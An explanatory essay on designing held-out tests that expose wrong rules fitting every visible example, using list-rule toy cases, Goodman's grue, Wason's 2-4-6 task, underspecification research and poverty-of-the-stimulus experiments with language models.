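# Held-out tests for detecting wrong rules that fit every visible example

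## How a wrong rule can fit every example

Inductive learning means inferring a general rule from particular examples. A student does this when working out a grammar rule from sample sentences, and a machine-learning program does it when fitting a model to data. The learner can arrive at a rule that fits every example but gives wrong answers elsewhere. The usual check is a held-out test, in which the tester sets aside some cases with known answers, lets the learner settle on a rule from the rest, and then tries the rule on the cases set aside. Whether this catches a wrong rule depends a good deal on which cases the tester chose.

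### Three rules for the same lists

Suppose a teacher has in mind a rule that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. The teacher gives a learner three examples:

- [1, 4, 7] gives 7
- [2, 5] gives 5
- [3, 8, 9] gives 9

These three lists and their answers are the *visible examples*, the cases that the learner or its developer can see. In machine learning, they may be training data, demonstrations or a program's public tests. The *intended rule*, the one the teacher meant, is "return the largest number". But all three lists are in ascending order, so "return the last number" gives the same answers. So does a *lookup table* that stores only these three lists and their answers, though it contains no general rule.

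"Last number" and the lookup table are *rival rules*, meaning they fit every visible example but give a different answer from the intended rule on some other case. For [9, 2, 6], the intended rule gives 9, "last number" gives 6 and the table gives nothing. Rules that differ only in wording are not rivals. "Sort the list in ascending order and take the final number" sounds unlike "largest number", but the two agree on every list, so no test can or needs to separate them. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar pair for the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. The formulas (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ) agree at every whole number n, and the survey counts both as correct.

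To find out which rule the learner has picked up, the teacher needs a *held-out set* of cases with known answers, which the teacher keeps from the learner and uses only to judge it. The teacher scores the learner's answers against the known ones, which are called the *answer key*. Here the teacher can write the key by applying "largest number" to some new lists.

A learner's *language* is the set of rules it can express, and the *version space* is the set of those rules that fit every visible example. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a learning method that keeps track of the version space and removes the rules that conflict with each new example. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

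Suppose a small language has six rules: first number, third number, last number, largest number, largest prime number and largest odd number. The example [1, 4, 7] → 7 eliminates "first number", which would give 1. The example [2, 5] → 5 eliminates "third number", because the list has no third number. The example [3, 8, 9] → 9 eliminates "largest prime number", which would give 3. The version space now holds "last number", "largest number" and "largest odd number". The teacher may well have overlooked "largest odd number", which survives only because all three answers are odd.

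### Why more examples of the same kind do not help

More examples can rule out some wrong rules. Suppose the teacher adds [3, 6, 8], which gives 8. This rules out "largest odd number", which would give 3, and the three-row lookup table, which has no entry for the new list. A learner can add a fourth row, but the longer table will fail in the same way on the next unfamiliar list.

"Last number" still fits, and it will fit any other ascending list, because the last number in an ascending list is the largest. A thousand such lists would not help distinguish "last" from "largest" any more than the original three did. Both rules predict the correct answer to every ascending list with certainty, so each new example leaves the odds between them unchanged.

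A held-out set of ascending lists would also fail to expose "last number" as the wrong rule. The lookup table would score zero on it, but "last number" would score 100%. A teacher could rightly conclude from that score that the learner had found a general rule, but could easily assume, wrongly, that it was the intended one.

The wrong rule fit because of the order in which the teacher wrote the numbers in each list. Three examples could have been enough if the teacher had shuffled each list. The largest number would then have come last in all three with probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 18. In the other 17 cases, at least one example would have contradicted the rule "last number".

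Sometimes a wrong rule matches the right one on every case of the familiar kind, and then shuffling doesn't help. The essay *What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction* discusses a puzzle called Petals Around the Rose, in which a player sees five dice and a number and has to work out how the number comes from the dice. The number is the total count of petals, where a dot in the centre of a face is a rose and the dots around it are its petals. A three has two petals, a five has four, and a one has none. Even faces also have none because they lack a centre dot. A player can get the same number by subtracting one from each odd face, ignoring the even faces, and adding up the results. The two rules agree on all 7,776 possible rolls of five six-sided dice, so no number of ordinary rolls could expose the arithmetic rule as wrong. It fails on twelve-sided dice, whose pentagonal faces have a different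 arrangement of dots.

### Grue, and why fit alone cannot choose

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its general form in 1955 with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains that a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but for an emerald first examined after *t*, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

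Changing the time or the colour produces endless such predicates, and the same construction works for lists of numbers. One such rule is "return the largest number if the list has fewer than fifty numbers, and otherwise return the first". Replacing fifty with any other whole number above three gives another rule that fits the three visible examples. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so choosing among them requires a criterion besides fit.

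Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as a trick just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. People whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so the form of the words gives no reason to treat "grue" as the defective one.

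Goodman answered that people favour "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it in many past generalisations and have hardly used "grue". When two hypotheses have the same record of success, people choose the one stated in better-entrenched words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this describes how people choose their predicates. It does not prove that they choose correctly, and it makes the choice depend on the language they happen to have used.

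The list rivals are easier to test than grue because anyone can write down [9, 2, 6] today, while testing grue means waiting until after *t* to examine an emerald.

A learner's tendency to prefer some fitting rules over others is called *inductive bias*. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition, under which bias is any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the examples. The term is neutral here. A bias can be a preference or a limit on what the learner can represent.

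*What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction* reports how many example rolls of five six-sided dice several kinds of learning program needed before they answered every roll in a separate test set correctly. A neural network whose design ignores the order of the dice needed six. A general-purpose network needed more than a thousand, even after extensive tuning. A plain linear regression on the five face values never succeeded, because the correct answer is not a linear function of those values.

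Ignoring order is the right bias for this puzzle. It would also help the learner of the list rule, because a learner that ignores order cannot represent "last number" and so could not choose it by mistake. But if the teacher had meant "last number", the same learner could not have learned the rule from any number of examples.

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning make Goodman's point quantitative. If every possible assignment of answers to the unseen cases carries equal weight, every learner does exactly as well on those cases, on average, as random guessing. A learner that is given only data and does better than guessing must therefore have an inductive bias that suits the problem and did not come from the data.

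*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Each of the other 16 inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit these examples. For any unseen input, such as 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions return each possible output.

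The rules f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) both fit the three examples, because the product is zero at the observed inputs 4, 8 and 11. For the input 0, the first rule, which most people would guess, gives 0, while the second gives 9 in arithmetic modulo 19. Experience with earlier problems does not, on its own, show which rule is right. Ebtekar and colleagues repeat the count with whole problems in place of single inputs and find that the problems already solved do not narrow down the answer to the next one.

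Researchers disagree about how far to take this. David Wolpert, who published early versions of the theorems in the 1990s, read them as showing that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) see no good reason for the equal weighting on which that reading rests, and they argue that such weighting amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible.

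They keep the narrower lesson that no learner working from data alone is good at everything. They add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model the user supplies, so the bias is a stated choice and we can ask how well a method does relative to it. The six-rule language above was such a model, and its user ruled out the fifty-number cut-off by leaving it off the list.

### Three failures with the same score

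A low score on a held-out set does not by itself show that the learner has a wrong rule. Suppose three learners have seen the original visible examples and now take a test of six new lists. Learner A always applies "last number". Learner B has the right rule but sometimes overlooks the largest number and returns the next largest. Learner C has only memorised the visible examples and answers 9 for any other list.

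| Held-out list | Answer key | A: wrong rule | B: right rule, applied badly | C: no general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 6, 9] | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| [3, 5, 8] | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| [4, 6] | 6 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| [9, 2, 6] | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| [5, 9, 1] | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| [8, 3, 4] | 8 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Score | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

All three learners score 50%, so a tester has to look at the individual answers to distinguish them. Learner A is right on every ascending list and wrong on every other, and its wrong answers are all ones that the rule "last number" predicts. Learner B makes mistakes on both ascending and other lists. Learner C is right only where the answer is 9, so its score depends on how many nines are in the key and would be zero on a test without any. Six items are too few to establish any of these patterns firmly, but they are enough to show a tester which patterns to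 investigate.

The distinction matters because the learners need different help. Learner A needs examples in which the largest number is not last, and would gain nothing from practice on ascending lists. Learner B already has the rule and might need only practice or a slower procedure. Learner C has not yet generalised. A tester could also ask each learner for its rule, which would help here, although a correct answer and a correct stated rule do not always go together, as AI models' results on grid puzzles show.

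To deal with a coherent rival such as "last number", the tester can look for new cases on which the fitting rules give different answers and check which rule gets them right. If no such case is available, the learner or its developer can prefer one of the rules that fit, such as the one with the shortest description.

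## Which test cases can refute a rule, and how many are needed

The *disagreement region* of two rules is the set of inputs on which they give different answers. For "largest number" and "last number", it contains every list in which some earlier number is larger than the last one, such as [9, 2, 6]. A test item from this region is a *diagnostic item*. Only a diagnostic item can expose a learner that wrongly follows "last number", because that rule gives the right answer on all other lists.

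Each rival rule has its own disagreement region. The list [3, 6, 8], which ruled out "largest odd number" earlier, is in that rule's region but not in the region for "last number". The list [8, 3, 5] is in both regions, since the right answer is 8 and both rivals give 5. A tester who has thought of several rivals can often test for all of them with a few items.

The region also depends on which inputs can occur. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, had twelve language models play Eleusis, a card game in which players work out a secret rule about which card may follow which. Suppose the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first accepted card is red. Every later accepted card must also be red, so "red cards only" always gives the same answer as the secret rule in that game. Louapre's scoring program simulates 100 random continuations of the game and compares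 the two rules on all 52 cards at every turn, so it accepts "red cards only". The two rules would disagree immediately in a new game that opened with a black card. A tester has to decide which inputs the rule must cover before looking for cases that could refute it.

### Which side of the guess to test

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports an experiment on how people choose their own test cases. Participants were told that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. They then proposed other triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit. The hidden rule was "any three numbers in ascending order".

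A typical first guess is "rising by two", and a natural way to check it is to try 8-10-12 or 20-22-24. Both get a yes, but so would any other triple that rises by two, because all such triples are ascending. Testing them therefore can't show that the guess is wrong. The triple 1-5-20 would refute it, because the guess predicts a no and the experimenter says yes.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Six of the 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt, and 21 had announced it by the end. The ratio of triples that broke a participant's current guess to triples that fit it averaged 1.79 among those who were right first time and 0.24 among those whose first announcement was wrong.

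A rule that answers only yes or no amounts to a set, namely the cases that get a yes. The disagreement region then consists of the cases that belong to one set and not the other. Where it lies depends on how the guess relates to the truth, and Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FalsifyBench*, go through the possible relations one by one. With "ascending" as the truth, they look like this:

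| Guess | Relation to the truth | What can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Rising by two" | Narrower | A triple outside the guess that gets a yes, such as 1-5-20 |
| "Three different numbers" | Broader | A triple inside the guess that gets a no, such as 6-4-2 |
| "Three even numbers" | Overlapping | Either kind: 6-4-2 is inside and gets a no, 1-5-20 is outside and gets a yes |
| "Descending" | Disjoint | Any triple inside the guess, or any ascending triple |

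No test case can refute a guess that matches the true rule. A case that falls outside a wrong guess may also fail to refute it. For example, the triple 6-4-2 lies outside "rising by two", but it gets a no, just as that guess predicts. The first example, 2-4-6, should rule out any guess that has no triples in common with the true rule, because 2-4-6 fits the true rule and so can't fit the guess.

Psychologists came to call the habit of trying only cases that fit one's guess "confirmation bias", and many treated it as an error. Klayman and Ha (1987) partly defended the habit in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, calling it a *positive test strategy*. A positive test is a case that should get a yes if the guess is right, and a negative test is one that should get a no. A positive test can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule or partly overlaps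 it, but not one that lies wholly inside it. Most players of Wason's task make a guess of this last kind, because 2-4-6 suggests a narrow rule and the hidden rule is very broad.

Positive tests can be much more likely than negative tests to refute a wrong guess. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, and the guess and the true rule each cover ten, five of which they share. A random positive test refutes the guess half the time, because five of the ten cases the guess covers don't fit the true rule. A random negative test refutes it only about 0.5% of the time, because only five of the 990 cases outside the guess fit the true rule. When the true rule covers few cases, most negative tests give the expected no and so don't refute the guess.

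### How language models choose tests

Bertolazzi and colleagues built games that put a language model in the position of Wason's participants. The model sees three items from a narrow category, for example a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, which are all vertebrates. The hidden rule is a broader category, here "animal". On each of up to 20 turns, the model either names three new items and learns whether all of them fit, or announces a rule. A wrong announcement does not end the game. A separate call to the same model acts as referee.

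Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, and GPT-5-Nano in 12%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, found it in 41%. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models with a higher share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). Only 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it lost, compared with 20% in the games it won.

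This does not show that negative tests are better in general, because the games start the player with a guess that is too narrow. The 100 games also used only five hidden rules, and "artifact" was far harder than "animal" for almost every model. The correlation does not establish a cause either, since a player that has run out of ideas may fall back on positive tests. Many lost games contained a different kind of guess, about the words themselves, such as "all items start with the letter a". For GPT-5.2-Chat, 92% of lost games included at least one such guess.

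Jhaveri and colleagues came closer to testing the cause, because they changed how the same models chose their tests. Their games again used number triples. Each game began with a triple that fit four plausible rules, including the hidden one, and ran for up to 45 rounds of guess, test and answer. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eleven settings with 80 games each.

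The study compared a plain prompt with two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the player to take one property of the last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. The player is told "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so a triple that breaks the main rule counts as an example of MED rather than a failure.

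In the six settings with step-by-step reasoning, average success rose from 42% with the plain prompt to 55% with Think-in-Opposites and 57% with Dual-Goal. In the five settings without it, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. The abstract's "from 42% to 56%" therefore matches only the settings with reasoning.

The prompts usually led to more negative tests and more correct rules, which supports the idea that the choice of tests matters. But test choice doesn't fully explain success. Turning on reasoning raised the success rate of one model, Qwen3-32B, from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

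That ratio also undercounts useful tests when rules overlap. One of the study's starting triples, (79, 43, 31), fits both "all prime" and "non-increasing". A player who guesses "all prime" might then try (31, 43, 79), which fits the guess. If the hidden rule is "non-increasing", the answer is no and the guess is refuted, yet the study counts the test as confirming. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but keep Wason's measure because the hidden rules in their study are generally broad.

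A player's confidence in a rule is a poor substitute for a good test. When models playing Louapre's card games reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right closer to 20% of the time.

### How many random items a test needs

Someone writing a held-out test has an advantage over Wason's players, because the tester already knows the intended rule, though not the learner's rule. A tester who suspects a particular rival can choose items from its disagreement region. A tester with no suspect can draw items at random, and the chance that some of them land in the learner's disagreement region is easy to calculate.

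Let *d* be the share of the test source that lies in the disagreement region. A random item misses the region with probability 1 − *d*, so *n* independently drawn items all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. In that case, the wrong rule gets a perfect score.

Suppose 95% of the lists in a source are ascending and the other 5% are shuffled lists of three different numbers. A shuffled list ends with its largest number one time in three, so the rule "last number" fails on two-thirds of the shuffled lists, or 3.3% of the whole source, and scores 96.7% on average. The chance that a random test includes none of the lists where the rule fails is 51% with 20 items and 3.4% with 100.

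If the tester instead uses only the shuffled lists, "last number" passes each item with probability 1/3 and passes five in a row with probability 1/243, or 0.4%. Five lists chosen this way are more likely to refute the rule than 100 chosen at random. The next table compares four sources of test items.

| Source of the test items | Share on which "last number" fails | Average score of "last number" | Items needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
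|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending lists only | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |
| 95% ascending, 5% shuffled | 3.3% | 96.7% | 89 |
| Shuffled lists of three | 66.7% | 33.3% | 3 |
| Lists whose largest number is not last | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A single failure may not alert the tester. If the pass mark is 95 out of 100, the rule "last number" will pass a test drawn from the mixed source about 88% of the time, usually with a few errors that look like careless mistakes. Scoring the shuffled lists separately would show the problem, because the rule would get only about a third of them right.

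The same formula gives a limit on how wrong a rule can be after a perfect score. Setting the chance of a perfect score to 5% gives (1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − d) ≈ −3. For small d, ln(1 − d) is close to −d, so d is about 3/n. After 100 correct answers out of 100, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the learner's rule differs from the answer key on no more than about 3% of the source. After 300 out of 300, the limit is about 1%.

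The 95% means that if the rule failed on more than 3% of items from the source, 100 correct answers in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the learner has the right rule. The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the source of the test items. After 1,000 correct answers on ascending lists, the limit would be 0.3%, but it would not apply to shuffled lists.

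The calculation also requires independent items. If a tester writes ten lists and makes ten near-copies of each, the 100 items may carry little more information than the original ten. It also requires that the tester has not already used the items to choose or adjust the learner, since reuse makes a perfect score easier to get.

### Equal scores on a random split

In machine learning, the usual held-out set is a *random split*, which the developer draws by chance from the same source as the visible examples. If few items in that source distinguish between the rules that fit the visible examples, few in the random split will. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem and measured it in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that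 do equally well on held-out data from the training source.

Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. An epidemic with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 a day, so no held-out case from the early weeks could separate them. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second.

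D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Their accuracy on ImageNet's own held-out images was nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

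The spread was narrower on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The standard deviation there was only 0.2 points, but copies with almost the same score still made different mistakes. On average, two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16.0% of ImageNet images.

These classifiers are old, and the variation in their results doesn't show that any one copy follows a simple rival rule like "last number". D'Amour and colleagues did show that a random split could not distinguish models that behaved differently on other inputs. The difference came from the random seed, which a developer would normally have no reason to examine.

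*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes during the training of a single language model by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. One of the tests shows the model three solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic gives 8, while a model that continues the pattern of answers gives 4. Both rules fit the three visible examples, so the last sum is a diagnostic item.

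The model OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its accuracy fell to 0% at 2.19 trillion tokens and returned to 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Results on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout, so a developer watching only those datasets would have missed the change.

The choice of checkpoint also affected what the model learned from later training. Wen and colleagues gave different checkpoints the same further training, or *fine-tuning*, on examples of insecure code. Other researchers had found that such training can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Here it made some checkpoints more likely to choose such answers and others slightly less likely.

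In another experiment, Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints, one that had done consistently well on their small tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same training in mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%.

A held-out result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, and the developer needs to run the diagnostic items again after further training. One set of diagnostic items also can't replace another, because a checkpoint's results on one dataset usually correlated only weakly with its results on another, even when both tested for the same kind of mistake.

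### Scoring each item or the whole task

When a test covers many rules, its average score can hide how often the learner has got any one rule completely right. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) measured both using ConceptARC-100, a test of 1,600 puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The solver sees three example pairs and must then produce the output for ten new grids. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

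The best of the eight pretrained models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the individual grids right. It got at least one grid right in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten right in only 23.17%. The study leaves out proprietary models, so these figures don't describe the strongest systems of 2026.

If every grid had been equally hard and every mistake independent, a model with 63.48% accuracy would have got all ten grids right in only about 1% of puzzles and at least one right in practically all of them. The real results were much more clustered. Qwen3.5-27B solved some puzzles completely and got every grid wrong in about 7% of puzzles. Such clustering is expected if the model often has the right rule for a puzzle and often lacks it, but it would also occur if the model found some rules much harder to carry out than others.

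Ten correct answers out of ten are good evidence for a rule, but a different rule could also produce them. By the exact version of the earlier calculation, the solver's rule could still fail on up to 26% of the grids that the puzzle could produce. The original ConceptARC had three test grids per puzzle, and three correct answers allow a failure rate of up to 63%. Adding more puzzles does not help, because each puzzle has its own rule and n in the formula counts only the items that test one rule.

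However, requiring ten correct grids out of ten can fail a solver that has the right rule. A solver that makes a mistake on 10% of grids will get all ten right only 35% of the time. That error rate is plausible when every cell must be right. On a grid of 100 cells, a solver that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently, will still get about one grid in ten wrong.

A wrong rule that disagrees with the right one on 10% of the grids would also score ten out of ten 35% of the time. Its scores would have the same distribution as those of a solver that has the right rule but slips at random at the same rate. A score of nine out of ten is therefore compatible with both, and we can't tell them apart by counting right answers.

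A third possibility is that the puzzle is at fault. Mondorf and colleagues checked their puzzles by hand and found that in 6.2% of the first drafts, either the rule was applied inconsistently or the example pairs did not determine it. In an ambiguous puzzle, a solver could choose a reasonable rule that fits every visible example and still lose marks. They corrected these puzzles before testing the models. They also found that in 68.88% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model, so unsolvable grids are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

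More visible examples greatly improved one system. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the example pairs. With three pairs per puzzle, it got all ten grids right in 2% of puzzles. With 24 pairs, it did so in 58.3%, and its accuracy on individual grids was 77.4%. This beat every pretrained model, although VARC had eight times as many examples. Each puzzle's program varies its grids, so the extra pairs could rule out wrong rules that fit the first three. Extra pairs that didn't vary in the relevant way would not have ruled them out, as the ascending lists showed.

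The tester can interpret a single miss by looking at the wrong answer, as with the three learners earlier, and then trying the item again. If a learner that gave 6 for [9, 2, 6] gives 9 on a second attempt, the first answer was probably a slip. If it gives 6 again and makes the same kind of mistake on other shuffled lists, it is probably following "last number". A *neighbour item* such as [2, 6, 9] has the same numbers, but both rules give 9, so a correct answer there helps confirm that the order of the numbers caused the failure.

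## Writing test items on which rival rules disagree

A tester who suspects particular rival rules can write items by hand whose answers show which rule the learner used. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the intended rule and every plausible rival.
2. Check that the visible examples fit all of these rules, and move any example that does not into the held-out set.
3. Write diagnostic items, if possible ones on which every rule gives a different answer.
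4. Add neighbour items, on which the rules agree.
5. For each answer, record which rule predicts it as well as whether it is right.

Keeping all diagnostic items out of the visible examples suits an experiment on inductive bias, where the examples have to stay ambiguous so that the learner's own bias determines which rule it learns. A developer who wants a learner with the right rule would instead put some diagnostic items among the visible examples and keep others for the test. In both cases, the designer has to know which rules fit the visible examples.

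Suppose the teacher of the list rule names three rivals: "last number", "largest odd number" and a new one, "the larger of the two ends", which ignores every number between the first and the last. All three fit [1, 4, 7], [2, 5] and [3, 8, 9].

| Test list | Largest (intended) | Last | Larger of the two ends | Largest odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 7, 8, 2] | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| [5, 9, 2] | 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
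| [9, 6, 2] | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| [2, 6, 9] | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first list is the most useful because each rule gives a different answer. A learner that answers 4 has probably compared the two ends. The last list is a neighbour item, so a wrong answer there suggests a slip or a rule that the teacher has not thought of. Answers that no listed rule predicts need their own column in the score sheet. If they are common, the teacher has probably missed a rival rule.

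Answers can be scored by the rule they fit even when there is no right answer. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) taught people nonsense words that stood for coloured circles. In one trial, participants learned that "dax" meant red and had to guess what "zup" meant, with only red and blue to choose from. What they had seen did not determine the answer, and the researchers told them that several answers were reasonable. Of the 22 participants, 18 answered with a single blue circle, as people would if they assumed that different words have different meanings.

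Another of their experiments did have right answers, and included a word that reversed the order of whatever stood on either side of it. If "dax" meant red, "lug" meant blue and "kiki" was the reversing word, "dax kiki lug" meant blue, then red. A single rival rule, which kept the original order, fitted 23.3% of the wrong answers to instructions with the reversing word.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus design

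The method comes from linguistics, where researchers call it the *poverty-of-the-stimulus design*, after an argument by Noam Chomsky about how children learn grammar. To turn "The cat has gone" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "has" to the front. A child who hears only short sentences could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary, when the actual rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause.

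The two rules disagree on "The boy who has talked can read". The main-clause rule gives "Can the boy who has talked read?" and the word-order rule gives "Has the boy who talked can read?" Chomsky argued that the preference for structure must be innate, because children reliably settle on the main-clause rule even though their input does not favour it over the word-order rule.

The experimental design, which dates from a 2006 paper by Colin Wilson, trains a learner on sentences that fit both kinds of rule and tests it on sentences that separate them. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, applied it to BERT, an early language model that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. They gave BERT further training in sorting sentences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A typical training pair was:

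- "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" (acceptable)
- "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" (unacceptable)

In every training sentence of this experiment, the clause beginning with "who" describes the subject, so the main auxiliary is also the last one. "Move the main auxiliary" and "move the last auxiliary" fit these sentences equally well. In the test sentences the clause describes the object, as in "Has the man seen the cat who is going?", so the main auxiliary now comes first. A learner that moves the last auxiliary will instead prefer "Is the man has seen the cat who going?"

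Three other experiments with the same design covered reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the tense of the verb in a subordinate clause, and the word "any", which normally needs a negation. For each experiment, Warstadt and Bowman trained 20 classifiers that differed only in the random seed. They gave credit for a test pair only if the classifier labelled both sentences correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

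All 20 classifiers got more than 99% of the question pairs right. The median was also above 99% for tense and above 92% for reflexives, although some reflexive classifiers got only about half the pairs right. For "any", the median was effectively zero.

That zero alone does not show which wrong rule the classifiers had learned. Warstadt and Bowman had in mind a rival rule based on word order, "accept the sentence if the negation comes before 'any'". The next table shows the predictions for a test pair from this rule and from another rule that fits the training sentences.

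| Test sentence | Correct label | "Negation before 'any'" | "'Any' near the end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs. | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs. | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Both rival rules get the pair wrong, but in different ways. Six of the 20 classifiers sorted the test pairs consistently, and all six followed the pattern in the last column, which nobody had predicted. This result doesn't fully identify their rule, because "any" comes near the end of these sentences exactly when it is in the main clause, so they could have been using either word order or structure. Warstadt and Bowman say that only further experiments could determine which.

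A designer can also get an ambiguous visible set by sorting existing data. Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) did this with image captions in *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* The caption "A girl with a hat walks" fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. "Girls with a hat walk" fits only the first rule. Kuribayashi and Baldwin separated the two kinds of caption with a program that analyses grammar, which gave them 348,861 ambiguous captions for training and 1,253 unambiguous ones for the test.

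The researchers paired each test caption with a second version that differed only in the form of the verb, so that each rule predicted a different version. They then recorded which version the model assigned the higher probability. Random choice would score 50%, and early in training the models scored below that when the training data contained few or no disambiguating captions. Scores below chance mean that the models favoured the nearest-noun rule rather than choosing at random.

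Automatic sorting can let disambiguating captions slip into the training set. Kuribayashi and Baldwin could partly check whether this affected their results. Their models came to prefer the subject rule only when the researchers deliberately added disambiguating captions, so any that had slipped in were too few to matter much.

### Networks trained on speech to children

BERT had read far more text than any child hears. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) returned to Chomsky's own example with more realistic input. They trained two kinds of neural network on 9.6 million words of speech addressed to children: LSTMs, an older type that reads one word at a time, and small Transformers, the type behind today's language models.

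In one experiment the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs in the collection. On a random split of 1,358 further pairs, the first word of the question was right nearly 100% of the time. But almost all natural questions fit both rules, so Yedetore and colleagues wrote two more sets of items:

- Diagnostic items such as "A boy who is playing can try", where the structural rule puts "can" first and the word-order rule puts "is" first.
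- Neighbour items such as "A girl was playing", where both rules put "was" first.

They scored the first word separately because it is enough to tell the two rules apart, and the networks seldom got a whole question right on these new sets. The networks did reasonably well on the neighbour items, so the new sentences were not simply too hard for them. On the diagnostic items, both kinds of network followed the word-order rule more often than the structural one.

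Breaking the results down by verb also showed that some of the networks' behaviour depended on particular words and matched neither of the two rules under test. With some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually began the question with the same word wherever it stood in the statement. With other pairs, they usually began it with a word that was not in the statement's pair.

In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues gave the networks six candidate questions for each statement instead of the usual two. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often preferred the pattern "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which removes the right auxiliary but puts the wrong one at the front. Only 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the Transformers' were fully consistent with a structural rule. A two-option test could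 not have revealed this mixed pattern.

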